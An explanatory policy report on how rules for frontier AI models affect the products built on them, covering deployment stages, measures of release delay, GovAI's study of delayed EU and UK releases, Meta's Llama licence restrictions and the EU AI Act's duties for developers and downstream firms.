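# How rules on frontier AI models reach the products built on them, and how long new models take to arrive

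## How a model gets from the laboratory into a product

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Its developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Many people use frontier models through other software, such as a coding assistant, a search tool or a program that drafts clinical notes. A firm that builds such software on a model it did not train is a product maker (a "downstream provider" in EU law). The business or public body that uses the finished product is a user organisation (a "deployer").

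Several recent laws and government orders apply to developers, but they also affect the companies that build products on the developers' models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed case for such rules, pointed out that developers release their models through channels that serve every sector at once. One of these is the API, the interface through which a product maker's software sends requests to the model. A single model can therefore end up in many unrelated applications, some of them safety-critical. They also proposed that a risk assessment should determine whether and how a developer releases a model, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release. The outcome would also determine what product makers can build with.

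### From training to everyday use

Seven stages lie between the training run and routine use, though some models skip one or stop partway.

| Stage | Who decides | Date that marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | End of the final training run |
| Use inside the developer | Developer | First day staff can use a version of the model |
| Limited release | Developer, sometimes at a government's request | First day a chosen outside organisation has access |
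| General availability | Developer, unless a rule requires approval | First day any ordinary customer can use the model |
| Cloud platforms | Developer and cloud company | Day the cloud company offers the model |
| Product maker's software | Product maker | Day users can select the model in the product |
| User organisation | Its managers and administrators | First day of routine use |

The public record of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is fairly good for the later stages but poor for the early ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), its communications staff had already used the model to analyse six months of speaking requests, but the announcement gives no date for when staff began using it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and that some models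 may never leave the company. The version staff use may also differ from the one customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which are built to comply with any request.

Anthropic has published more about these early stages. During training it saves copies of a model, called snapshots, and tests them for dangerous capabilities. It gave snapshots of Claude Opus 5 to its own staff and to outside pilot users, and based its final risk decision on both the version it meant to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the report on testing and safeguards that accompanies a release, is dated 24 July 2026. The model's knowledge runs to May, so training ended less than three months before release. Staff began using another model, Claude Mythos Preview,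 on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the 7 April date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to nearly 200 early-access partners, who tried it on real work and reported back. The partners seem to have included product makers, since the launch announcement quotes the chief executive of Cursor, a coding tool, comparing the model with its predecessor on long tasks. A firm with early access can do much of its testing before the public release.

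OpenAI then made GPT-5.5 generally available in two steps. Paying users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began to receive it on 23 April, and API customers got it on 24 April. OpenAI attributed the gap to the different safeguards that API use requires, and updated the system card, *GPT-5.5* (2026), on 24 April to describe them. The gap was short, but the distinction matters because product makers could not build on the model for their customers until 24 April, although an ordinary user would date the release to 23 April.

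Many organisations buy access through a cloud company instead of directly from the developer. Anthropic, for example, listed Claude Opus 4.7 on its own API and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. The cloud company also makes its own decisions at this stage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of when to release AI models, lists identity checks, rate limits, monitoring and staged access among the controls available to cloud and API providers. Release dates at this stage can be vague. Anthropic's public summary for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gives only "September 2026", which is too imprecise to measure a delay of days.

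GitHub began gradually rolling out GPT-5.5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, on 24 April, the same day as the API release. GitHub (2026) told business and enterprise customers that their administrators would have to enable the model before anyone could select it. A company could therefore pay for Copilot, where GPT-5.5 was described as "generally available", and still have no employees using the model. GitHub (2026) set the same condition for GPT-5.6 in July, with the policy off by default. That setting may have changed since, because GitHub later mentioned in *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents* that it had announced a global default policy for Copilot features in September.

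The user organisation makes that last decision. For a coding assistant, this may mean changing a setting. A hospital may first have to check the product against its own records and write new procedures. According to Commey, a business adopter has to weigh factors including operating cost, where its data will be stored, response time and the risk that the vendor changes the product.

### Five ways a rule on the developer reaches a product

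1. The rule changes when or where the model is available, for example through a pre-release review, in which a government body tests the model before general availability.
2. The rule takes an available model away, as United States export controls did in 2026 when they led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models, an episode that GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records.
3. The rule changes what the model will answer, often by way of a safety filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous.
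4. The rule changes the documents and contract terms that pass to the product maker, such as the usage information that the EU AI Act requires, which *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) summarises.
5. The rule moves duties and costs between firms: California's SB 53 binds only model developers, whereas the state's abandoned SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers and auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out.

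Release dates measure the first two fairly well but can miss the other three entirely. For instance, Anthropic sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their *System Card* (2026) describes Fable as the general-use version, with extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A maker of security software could get Fable on the first day, and so show no delay on a chart of release dates, but still lack the function it wanted.

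A rule can also apply before a model is in any product. SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Pistillo thinks it is still an open question whether the EU AI Act covers that stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* leans towards the view that it does when a company puts a system into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems that serve only scientific research.

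### What counts as a delay

Four intervals are easy to confuse.

- Regional delay is the time between a model's release in the United States and its release in another market.
- Integration delay is the time between general availability and the model's appearance in a given commercial product. For GPT-5.5 in Copilot it was one day counted from the ChatGPT release, and zero counted from the API.
- Adoption delay is the time between a product's appearance and its regular use across an industry. No single day marks the end of it, so any figure depends on what the person measuring counts as regular use.
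- Catch-up time is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's measured capability. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer.

Even when a model's release date is known precisely, some people may not be able to use the model from that date. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and immediately opened access to it on its own servers. It published the parameters on 27 July, but recommended running them on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. A small hospital could download the model that day but lack the hardware to run it. Commey therefore proposes that release records keep four dates for each model: announcement, access on the developer's servers, publication of the parameters, and deployment by the kind of user in question.

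None of these intervals is the delay that a rule caused. That delay is a subtraction:

delay caused by the rule = actual arrival date − date on which the model would otherwise have arrived

The first date is usually on record, but nobody can observe the second because it belongs to a course of events that did not happen. Researchers have to substitute another date, and the accuracy of their answer depends on how well they choose it.

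GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, compared when 375 releases by four developers reached the EU and the UK with when they came out in the United States. Where a model came late or never came, its researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason. The US release is a sensible reference point because it shows that the model existed and that the developer was willing to sell it, but it does not show that the European release would otherwise have come on the same day. In some cases, GovAI found that the main cause appeared to be a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and it calls its own attributions to regulation tentative. Models that never arrived are also difficult to measure because they have no arrival date from which to calculate a delay.

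The method does not work for a rule in the United States. If an American review delays a model everywhere, it delays the reference date as much as the others, so every regional delay is measured as zero. A researcher could use the developer's planned release date instead, but developers often keep that date private, and a company that expects a review may allow for it in the plan. The timing of past releases is an even weaker guide, because models come out at irregular intervals.

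A developer's own explanation does not always settle why a release was delayed. OpenAI attributed the one-day wait for GPT-5.5 in the API to safeguards, but an outsider cannot tell whether the API version would have been ready on 23 April without them or whether other engineering work would have taken the extra day anyway.

### Delays in sequence and in parallel

Even if the missing date were known, the same rule could still delay two products by very different amounts, depending on what else has to happen before each can go into use. If those tasks must be done one after another, the total time is the sum of their durations, but if they can be done at the same time, it is the duration of the longest task.

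The numbers in this example are invented. A model is ready for release on day 0, but a government review holds it back for 14 days. The maker of a coding tool is ready to switch to the model the day it comes out. A hospital needs 365 days to validate the model before its doctors may rely on it.

| Invented example | No review | Work starts after the review | Work runs during the review |
|---|---|---|---|
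| Coding tool, no further work | Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Hospital, 365 days of validation | Day 365 | Day 379 | Day 365 |

The review accounts for the coding tool's entire wait. The hospital is also delayed by 14 days if it can't start validation until the review ends, but that adds only 3.8% to a year-long process. There is no delay if the hospital can validate during the review.

Suppose a review takes *r* days and preparing the product takes *w* days. Without a review, the product is ready after *w* days. If preparation starts only after the review ends, the product is ready after *r* + *w* days, so the rule delays it by *r* days. If both start at the same time, the product is ready when the longer one finishes, so the rule delays it by *r* − *w* days, or not at all if *w* is larger. A two-week review would therefore delay a tool that needs ten days of preparation by four days, provided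 its maker could start preparing it as soon as the review began.

To work in parallel, the hospital needs access to the model during the review, which in practice means a place in the limited release. If it gets access only on day 5, it finishes on day 370, five days late. The model also has to come out of the review unchanged. If the reviewers require a new safety filter that alters the model's medical answers, the hospital may have to repeat part of its validation, which would delay it even though it worked in parallel.

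A short review can also cause a delay longer than the review itself. Suppose the hospital's committee approves new validation projects only every 90 days and next meets on day 10. A model that arrives on day 0 makes that meeting, but one held back by a two-week review arrives on day 14 and waits until day 100. The review has then delayed approval by three months, though most people would put much of the blame on the committee's schedule.

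Some product makers can test a model before its general release, so a wait for that release can affect them much less than their competitors. In 2026, GPT-5.6 reached general release about two weeks after OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced a limited preview at the United States government's request. Copilot added the model on 9 July, the day of its general release. By then, Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath, had been testing it "for months", as Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported. A company with that kind of access can finish its preparation before the public release, while a competitor outside the preview has to start on release day.

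How much a product loses also depends on what else its maker can use. In Commey's model, an actor gains a capability when it finishes deploying the released model or obtains an adequate substitute, whichever comes first. Commey had cybersecurity attackers and defenders in mind, and the paper's numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary software. Copilot's users can choose among several models. If a new one is two weeks late, they keep using the others, and their loss is the difference in quality between the new model and the best one already available. A hospital that has validated one particular model has no such choice, and replacing that model could require another year of checks.

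## Model releases delayed or withheld in the EU and UK

The main evidence on regional delay is GovAI's comparison of 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI found that 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. When a model came late, the usual reason seems to have been privacy law, which is much older than any rule on frontier models.

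### What GovAI counted

The percentages combine delays and non-releases, so a model released two months late counts as much as one never released. The researchers named a primary cause for each case but acknowledged that there might be others.

They found 68 delays and non-releases in total. This figure must add the two markets together, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which makes 67, or 68 allowing for rounding. A model delayed or withheld in both markets is therefore counted twice. If every model affected in the UK was also affected in the EU, the 68 cases involve only about 41 different models.

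| Primary cause | Cases | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 56 | 82% |
| Other causes, such as too little computing power | 9 | 13% |
| Not given in GovAI's summary | 3 | 4% |

The last three may be cases with no clear answer in public sources, but that is a guess. Across the two markets, the 375 models had 750 possible releases. Regulation was the main reason that 56 of these (7.5%) were late or did not happen.

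Meta had the highest rates of the four developers, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the other three combined must have been below the average. If Meta had made a quarter of the releases, for example, the combined EU rate for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be about 6%. A European firm that builds on Meta's models has therefore had a larger share of new models delayed or withheld than one that builds on OpenAI's.

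The most capable models were rarely delayed in the EU or UK. GovAI checked which model ranked highest at each point in time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. None of these top models reached the UK late, and only Claude 3 Opus reached the EU late, in 2024. That delay affected only the web app.

Delays also became less common over time. GovAI suggests that this was because developers had changed from research groups into businesses, with legal staff and a stronger interest in selling everywhere, and because European regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Experienced legal staff should help with the next law too, but guidance on data protection won't clarify a different law.

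GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or UK from January to May 2026. Some models, including GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, went only to selected organisations in those months. GovAI thinks US national security concerns, such as those behind the export controls on Anthropic's models, may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

### Claude 3 Opus

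Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. It said in the announcement, reproduced in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), that the API was generally available in 159 countries. People in the EU could not use the web app until 14 May, when Anthropic made it available to them along with an iPhone app and a Team plan for businesses (*Claude is now available in Europe*, 2024). GovAI's figure of 71 days is the time between these two dates.

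Until then, The Decoder reported, people in the EU could reach Claude only through the API or a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. The API had no regional delay, so a software company in Paris could start building on Opus the same day as a competitor in New York. For ten weeks, it could sell a Claude-based assistant to customers who had no access to Anthropic's own.

The delay affected individual users and businesses that wanted the chat service for their staff, but the businesses had a shorter wait. Anthropic had launched its business version only earlier that May, according to GDN Online, so European companies got it less than two weeks after everyone else. The regional delay for the same model was therefore zero, several days or 71 days, depending on the product.

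Anthropic gave no reason for the wait when it announced the European launch. The Decoder noticed in the legal documents that Anthropic's Irish subsidiary had become the data controller (the company legally responsible for how personal data is used) for users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. This suggests that Anthropic spent some of the time preparing for European data protection law. That probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because the change also covered the UK, where GovAI found no delay for Opus.

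### Meta's multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release the coming multimodal version of Llama, its family of open-weight models, in the EU. A multimodal model can work with images, audio or video as well as text. Meta cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). It still planned to release a larger text-only model in the EU, and both models in the UK.

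The first of these multimodal models came out on 25 September 2024 as part of Llama 3.2. Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. The agreement also incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy. As Durner quotes it in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, that policy does not grant those rights for multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The download pages on Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models, blocked access from the EU. Two small text-only models in the same release remained available.

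The policy makes an exception for the end users of a finished product. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains what this means for different companies and people:

| Who | What Meta's terms allow |
|---|---|
| Company based in the EU | No right to build on the multimodal models |
| Company based outside the EU | May build on them and sell the product in the EU |
| EU office of a company based elsewhere | Its developers may work with the models for that company |
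| Separate EU company affiliated with a non-EU one | May not take part in development or distribution |
| EU resident employed directly by a non-EU company | May use the models for work, but not privately |
| EU customer of a finished product | May use the product |

A firm in London could therefore build an image-search tool on Llama 3.2 and sell it in Dublin, but a Dublin firm could not build the same tool. Axios had reported in July that the decision might also stop foreign companies from offering such products in Europe. The actual outcome was milder for European customers but arguably worse for European product makers, because foreign competitors could serve the same customers with a model that European firms were not allowed to use.

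The delay to Claude 3 Opus and the restriction on Llama 3.2's multimodal models affected different groups in Europe, which a chart of release dates would not show. European product makers could use Opus from the start, while the public had to wait for Anthropic's app. The Llama models were withheld from product makers in the EU, but the public could still use them inside other companies' software.

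Meta kept the clause in later versions, although it had little to apply to in Llama 3.3. ptrdvn asked on that model's Hugging Face page, in a question titled *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, whether the restriction covered the 70-billion-parameter version, and Meta's team replied that the model was text only. The clause appears again in the Llama 4 policy, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences. The restriction has no end date.

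### Why data protection law was the main cause

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's general law on personal data, and the UK kept a nearly identical one after leaving. The GDPR applies to a shop's customer list as well as to a chatbot, and it sets no threshold for a model's size or ability. An organisation that uses personal data needs a legal basis, must tell people about the use and must respect certain rights, including the right to object in some circumstances.

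The GDPR can apply to a language model both during training and in use. The training material may contain personal data, such as social media posts or web pages about named people. Once the model is in use, people type personal information into it, and its answers may contain some too. Legislators wrote the GDPR before chatbots were common, so regulators had to work out how its general requirements applied to both stages.

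Meta's dispute shows how this can hold up a release. In May 2024 the company announced that it would train future models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. It said it had briefed EU regulators months earlier and had sent EU users more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out. Training was to begin in June, but regulators ordered Meta to pause, and about two weeks later data protection authorities across the region sent it dozens of further questions. Axios published its story on the withheld model in July.

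A company in that position doesn't know whether regulators will accept its plan or how long they will take to decide. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a developer cannot simply delete one person's posts from a trained model and may have to train it again. Waiting can therefore cost less than releasing the model, even if the law would eventually have allowed the release.

UK law is similar to the EU's, but Meta told Axios that it did not see the same uncertainty in the UK. Arnal (2025) uses this case in *AI at Risk in the EU* to argue that the EU's problem lies in how it implements the GDPR. She says the EU's complicated system of national authorities produces contradictory interpretations, whereas the UK quickly decided that Meta could go ahead with its training. GovAI reaches a similar view, attributing the EU's higher rate of delayed or withheld releases to more aggressive enforcement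 and slower clarification.

Some of the gap between 11% and 7% could come from missing language support, one of the non-regulatory causes that GovAI found. An American developer can launch in the UK in English, while the EU has 24 official languages. Language support is harder to use as an explanation for the Llama case, since Meta offered text models in the EU and withheld the multimodal ones.

Brazil had a similar dispute under a law modelled largely on the GDPR. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes how the Brazilian data protection authority suspended a change to Meta's privacy policy that allowed training on Brazilian users' data. The authority questioned Meta's legal basis, how clearly it had told people about the change and how easily they could opt out. It also objected that Meta had treated Brazilian and EU users differently despite the similar laws.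 Meta AI, the company's assistant, launched in Brazil in October 2024, while the authority's investigation was still open.

GovAI found that image, audio and real-time video features seemed to face greater barriers than text. This is probably because personal information is harder to remove from images and recordings. A developer can search text for names and telephone numbers and remove many of them, but a street photograph may show dozens of faces, and a voice recording can identify the speaker whatever they say. The GDPR is also stricter about biometric data, such as facial measurements, when a company uses it to identify someone.

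Live video also captures people who never chose to use the product. Meta planned to put its multimodal models into devices including its Ray-Ban smart glasses. Passers-by filmed by the glasses cannot accept the terms of service as the wearer can. A text chatbot can also receive information about third parties, but usually only when a user types it in.

### How reliable the figures are

Claims that regulation delayed a release rely on public sources, and much of the public information about release decisions comes from the developers. A company that wants looser rules benefits from blaming them for a delay. It may also prefer to cite regulation when its product is unfinished or it has too few chips to serve another market.

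ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* pointed out that Meta had not said exactly what its concerns were. Meta did tell Axios that it needed European training data for its products to reflect the region's culture and terminology. That may be a good reason to want the data, but it does not explain the licence, which let foreign companies sell Europeans products built on the model. This would be odd if the model was unsuitable for Europeans without such data. The terms make more sense as a way to limit Meta's legal exposure, to put pressure on regulators, or both.

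Meta also claimed that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. If so, the GDPR did not prevent such training in practice, and the three companies either judged the risk differently or had different dealings with regulators. Meta's regulatory explanation still had a basis in fact, since regulators had ordered the company to pause its training and the restriction on the model followed within weeks.

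Even so, 22 of the 56 cases attributed to regulation would have to be wrongly attributed before regulation's share fell to half of the 68. That many errors are possible if many of the attributions rest on company statements alone, but most of the errors would have to overstate the role of regulation. Some developers may have understated it by citing a technical reason when the problem was legal.

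The percentages are also a poor measure of how much Europeans lost. A small Llama model counts as much as the best model in the world, regardless of how many people would have used each. The percentages don't show how long the delays were or whether an adequate substitute was available. The check against the Epoch index partly makes up for this, and its result is reassuring for most product makers because the top model was delayed only once, and that delay did not affect the API. But a firm that needed to run a multimodal model on its own computers, perhaps because its data could not leave the building, may have had few good alternatives to Llama.

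The recent improvement is also somewhat uncertain. The four developers averaged about four releases a month over the whole eight years, which would give about 20 in the first five months of 2026. If each had an 11% chance of reaching the EU late or never, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance that all 20 would arrive on time. Developers have probably released models faster than that lately, which would make luck a less likely explanation. But they often release several models together, and a single legal decision can affect the whole group, which makes luck more likely. The longer decline is better evidence of improvement than the five months without a case.

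Some coverage went further than the study. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute wrote that the rules were stalling AI adoption, but GovAI measured when models became available, not whether businesses then used them. The article also gave the 56 cases without GovAI's caution about their cause. In the same article, John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, drew the more limited lesson that policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design and apply AI rules.

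The study found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release, but it can't show what the Act will do. The provisions on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data and became enforceable in August 2026, after the data ended. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. The European Parliament was also considering the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that would make the EU's data rules easier to apply to AI development. If it passes, it could reduce the main cause of past delays as enforcement of the AI Act begins.

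### European delays since June 2026

The clearest European delay since the end of GovAI's data involves Apple. In June 2026 the company said it had no date for bringing Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple claimed that EU regulators had rejected all its proposals under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that places special duties on the largest technology platforms (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). The EU disputed Apple's account, and ABC News reported that each side blamed the other (*Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

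GovAI's method would not have caught this case, because Apple is not one of the four developers it covers and Siri AI is a finished product. iPhone owners in the EU still go without the feature. The law involved, again, was not written for frontier models. Apple also cited regulatory concerns when it held back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in 2024.

The other case, reported in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (10 September 2026), concerns restricted access. Anthropic had offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations, so this kind of wait depends on whom the developer admits, and perhaps on what its own government allows. GovAI's finding of no delays in early 2026 applied to publicly released models, so it would not have included such a wait. A European security company that needs the strongest available model could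 be months behind an American competitor with access, even if every public release that year reaches both on the same day.

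## What the EU AI Act requires of developers and the firms that build on them

The EU AI Act requires developers to pass information to the companies that build products on their models, and many of those companies have duties of their own. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed a model's release.

The Act has separate rules for models and products. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models applies to the developers of those models. Its rules on "high-risk" AI systems cover products in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and apply to the companies that make them and the organisations that use them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the chapter on models through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most products, but the AI Office supervises those made by the same company as the model they use, according to the European Commission's *Commission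 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Frontier models easily meet these criteria. The duties apply once a model is available in the EU through an API, a cloud service, a download or a chatbot, wherever the developer is based.

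### The developer's documents

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and prepare three documents. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the Act's current wording on these documents.

| Document | Who gets it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | Training and testing process, evaluation results, computing power and energy use |
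| Information for product makers | Firms that intend to build on the model | Capabilities, limitations and technical details |
| Training-data summary | The public | The content used for training, on a template from the AI Office |

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum documentation that a model's developer must give to product makers. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, architecture and number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The developer must also describe the tools and instructions needed to build the model into a product, and the type, origin and curation of the model's training and testing data.

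This list leaves out the evaluation results and the training compute (the total number of operations used in training), which go only to the authorities. Article 53 also requires more broadly that product makers get "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a developer that supplied only the listed items might still fall short. The developer may, however, protect its trade secrets.

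Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation for authorities and product makers, unless their models have systemic risk (explained below). The Commission interprets this exemption narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use, for example, or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

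Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the level for an ordinary general-purpose model. Systemic risk roughly means that the model could cause large-scale harm that spreads through the products built on it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

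The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold or after learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing needs in advance, the notice may be due before training starts. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then:

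- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

None of this requires the developer to wait for the Commission's approval before release, but starting the risk assessment late could still delay the launch.

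### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting them, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which collects the required information and marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or product makers.

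A developer that signs the Code can use it to show it complies with the Act. The Commission then focuses on whether the developer follows the Code, and may count that in its favour when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means how it meets them, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, according to *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) by Open Future, a digital policy campaign group. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

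Whether a supplier has signed the Code makes little legal difference to a firm building on its model. Unless the open-source exemption applies, a firm building on one of Meta's models is entitled to the same information as one building on OpenAI's, though it may not receive that information on the Code's form.

### A firm that sells recruitment software

Suppose a firm in Milan sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The software sends each application to a frontier model through its developer's API.

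The developer's documents should answer many of the firm's practical questions. The acceptable use policy should show whether the developer allows its model to screen job applicants. The maximum input size determines how many applications the software can compare at once. The description of the training data might show whether the model has seen much Italian.

The firm also has to run its own tests to find out whether the model ranks equally qualified men and women differently. The developer may never have tested this, and if it has, the results aren't on the list of things it must share. Even a good general test of bias might not predict how the model behaves with this firm's instructions, scoring method and customers.

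Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), a legal analysis of how the Act divides duties, gives a similar HR screening system as an example. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will need to manage the product's risks, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and meet accuracy standards. It will also have to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the requirements.

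Employers that use the software will also have to follow the firm's instructions, train their staff, ensure that someone can intervene, monitor how the software performs and keep its logs for at least six months. In some cases they will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. They will have to stop using the software if it breaks the rules or poses a risk.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposal on data rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Commission give the same new date for uses such as recruitment.

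| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers that release new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those developers; duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment (previously 2 August 2026) |
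| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

The Milan firm therefore has 16 more months to prepare, and it is already entitled to the developer's documents. If its software chats with applicants, the firm must already tell them they are talking to an AI.

The high-risk rules may increase the integration delay. At present the firm could switch to a new model on the day it comes out. From December 2027 it would first have to check whether its risk assessment and accuracy figures still hold for the new model. That might take only days if the firm has automated its tests, but it would have to repeat the work each time it changed models.

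### When further training makes the firm a model provider

The firm might train the model further on past applications, a process called fine-tuning. If it changes the model enough, it becomes the legal provider of the modified model and takes on some of a developer's duties.

The Commission's usual test is whether the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10²⁵) and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models (a third of 10²³).

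The following numbers are invented. The model has 200 billion parameters, and the firm has 1 million applications of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). It trains on them three times, which makes 6 billion tokens. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 200 billion × 6 billion = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations

| What the firm knows about the original model | Limit | Share of the limit used |
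|---|---|---|
| Training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.04% |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 22% |

With a frontier model, the firm is far below the limit. Even if it didn't know the model's training compute, it would need about 460 million applications to reach the limit with the same method. The Commission says few modifications may meet the test now, but it expects more to do so as firms use more compute to modify models.

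The firm has less room in the last row, where five times as many applications would take it over the limit. A firm that fine-tunes a less powerful model therefore has a good reason to ask the developer how much compute was used to train it. Annex XII doesn't require the developer to answer, but the firm may be able to estimate the compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

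If the firm did cross the limit, it would have to document only its own changes and training data. It would also need a copyright policy and a public summary for the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one would too, and the firm would have to notify the Commission and take on extra safety duties that a recruitment company would find hard to meet. When the firm fine-tunes the model through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of the two companies has modified it. The Commission suggests that control of the model's trained parameters may be an important factor.

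A firm can also become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose an American developer's licence clearly excludes use of the model in the EU, including in products for the EU market. If a product maker sells a product built on the model in the EU anyway, the Commission regards the product maker as the model's provider. Meta's restriction on its multimodal Llama models probably doesn't have this effect, since its terms let firms based outside the EU sell products built on them in the EU.

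Teichmann still calls for clearer guidance on fine-tuning, perhaps a test based on how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether the firm has adapted it for a high-risk use. Compute is easier to measure, but a limit based on it can miss important changes. A small amount of training on biased hiring decisions could make a model's rankings of applicants much worse while using a tiny fraction of the limit. The firm would still be responsible for the resulting product under the high-risk rules, even if it stayed under the limit.

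### Whether the documents save product makers work

One advantage of the documents is that the developer can write down once what every product maker would otherwise have to find out separately. Product makers could not find out some of this information, such as the origin of the training data, through an API. The Commission argues that sharing information about the model helps product makers understand it and meet their own obligations. Teichmann also thinks a standard set of documents can give them what they need for their own risk management, but warns that this depends heavily on the quality of what the developer provides.

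Early evidence suggests that the quality of disclosures is poor. In December 2025 Open Future compared what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data for their new models. Mistral's technical documentation had a section whose title closely matched the wording of Annex XII. The section described a "diverse text and image dataset" in several languages, drawn from public, licensed and synthetic sources and from users of Mistral's products. The Milan firm would learn from this that the model was trained on several languages, but not how much of the data was Italian or how Mistral had selected it.

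Open Future complained about the public summaries, which the law had required for new models since that August. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* likewise reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The Commission could not yet impose fines, and Open Future suspected developers were waiting to see who would publish a full summary first.

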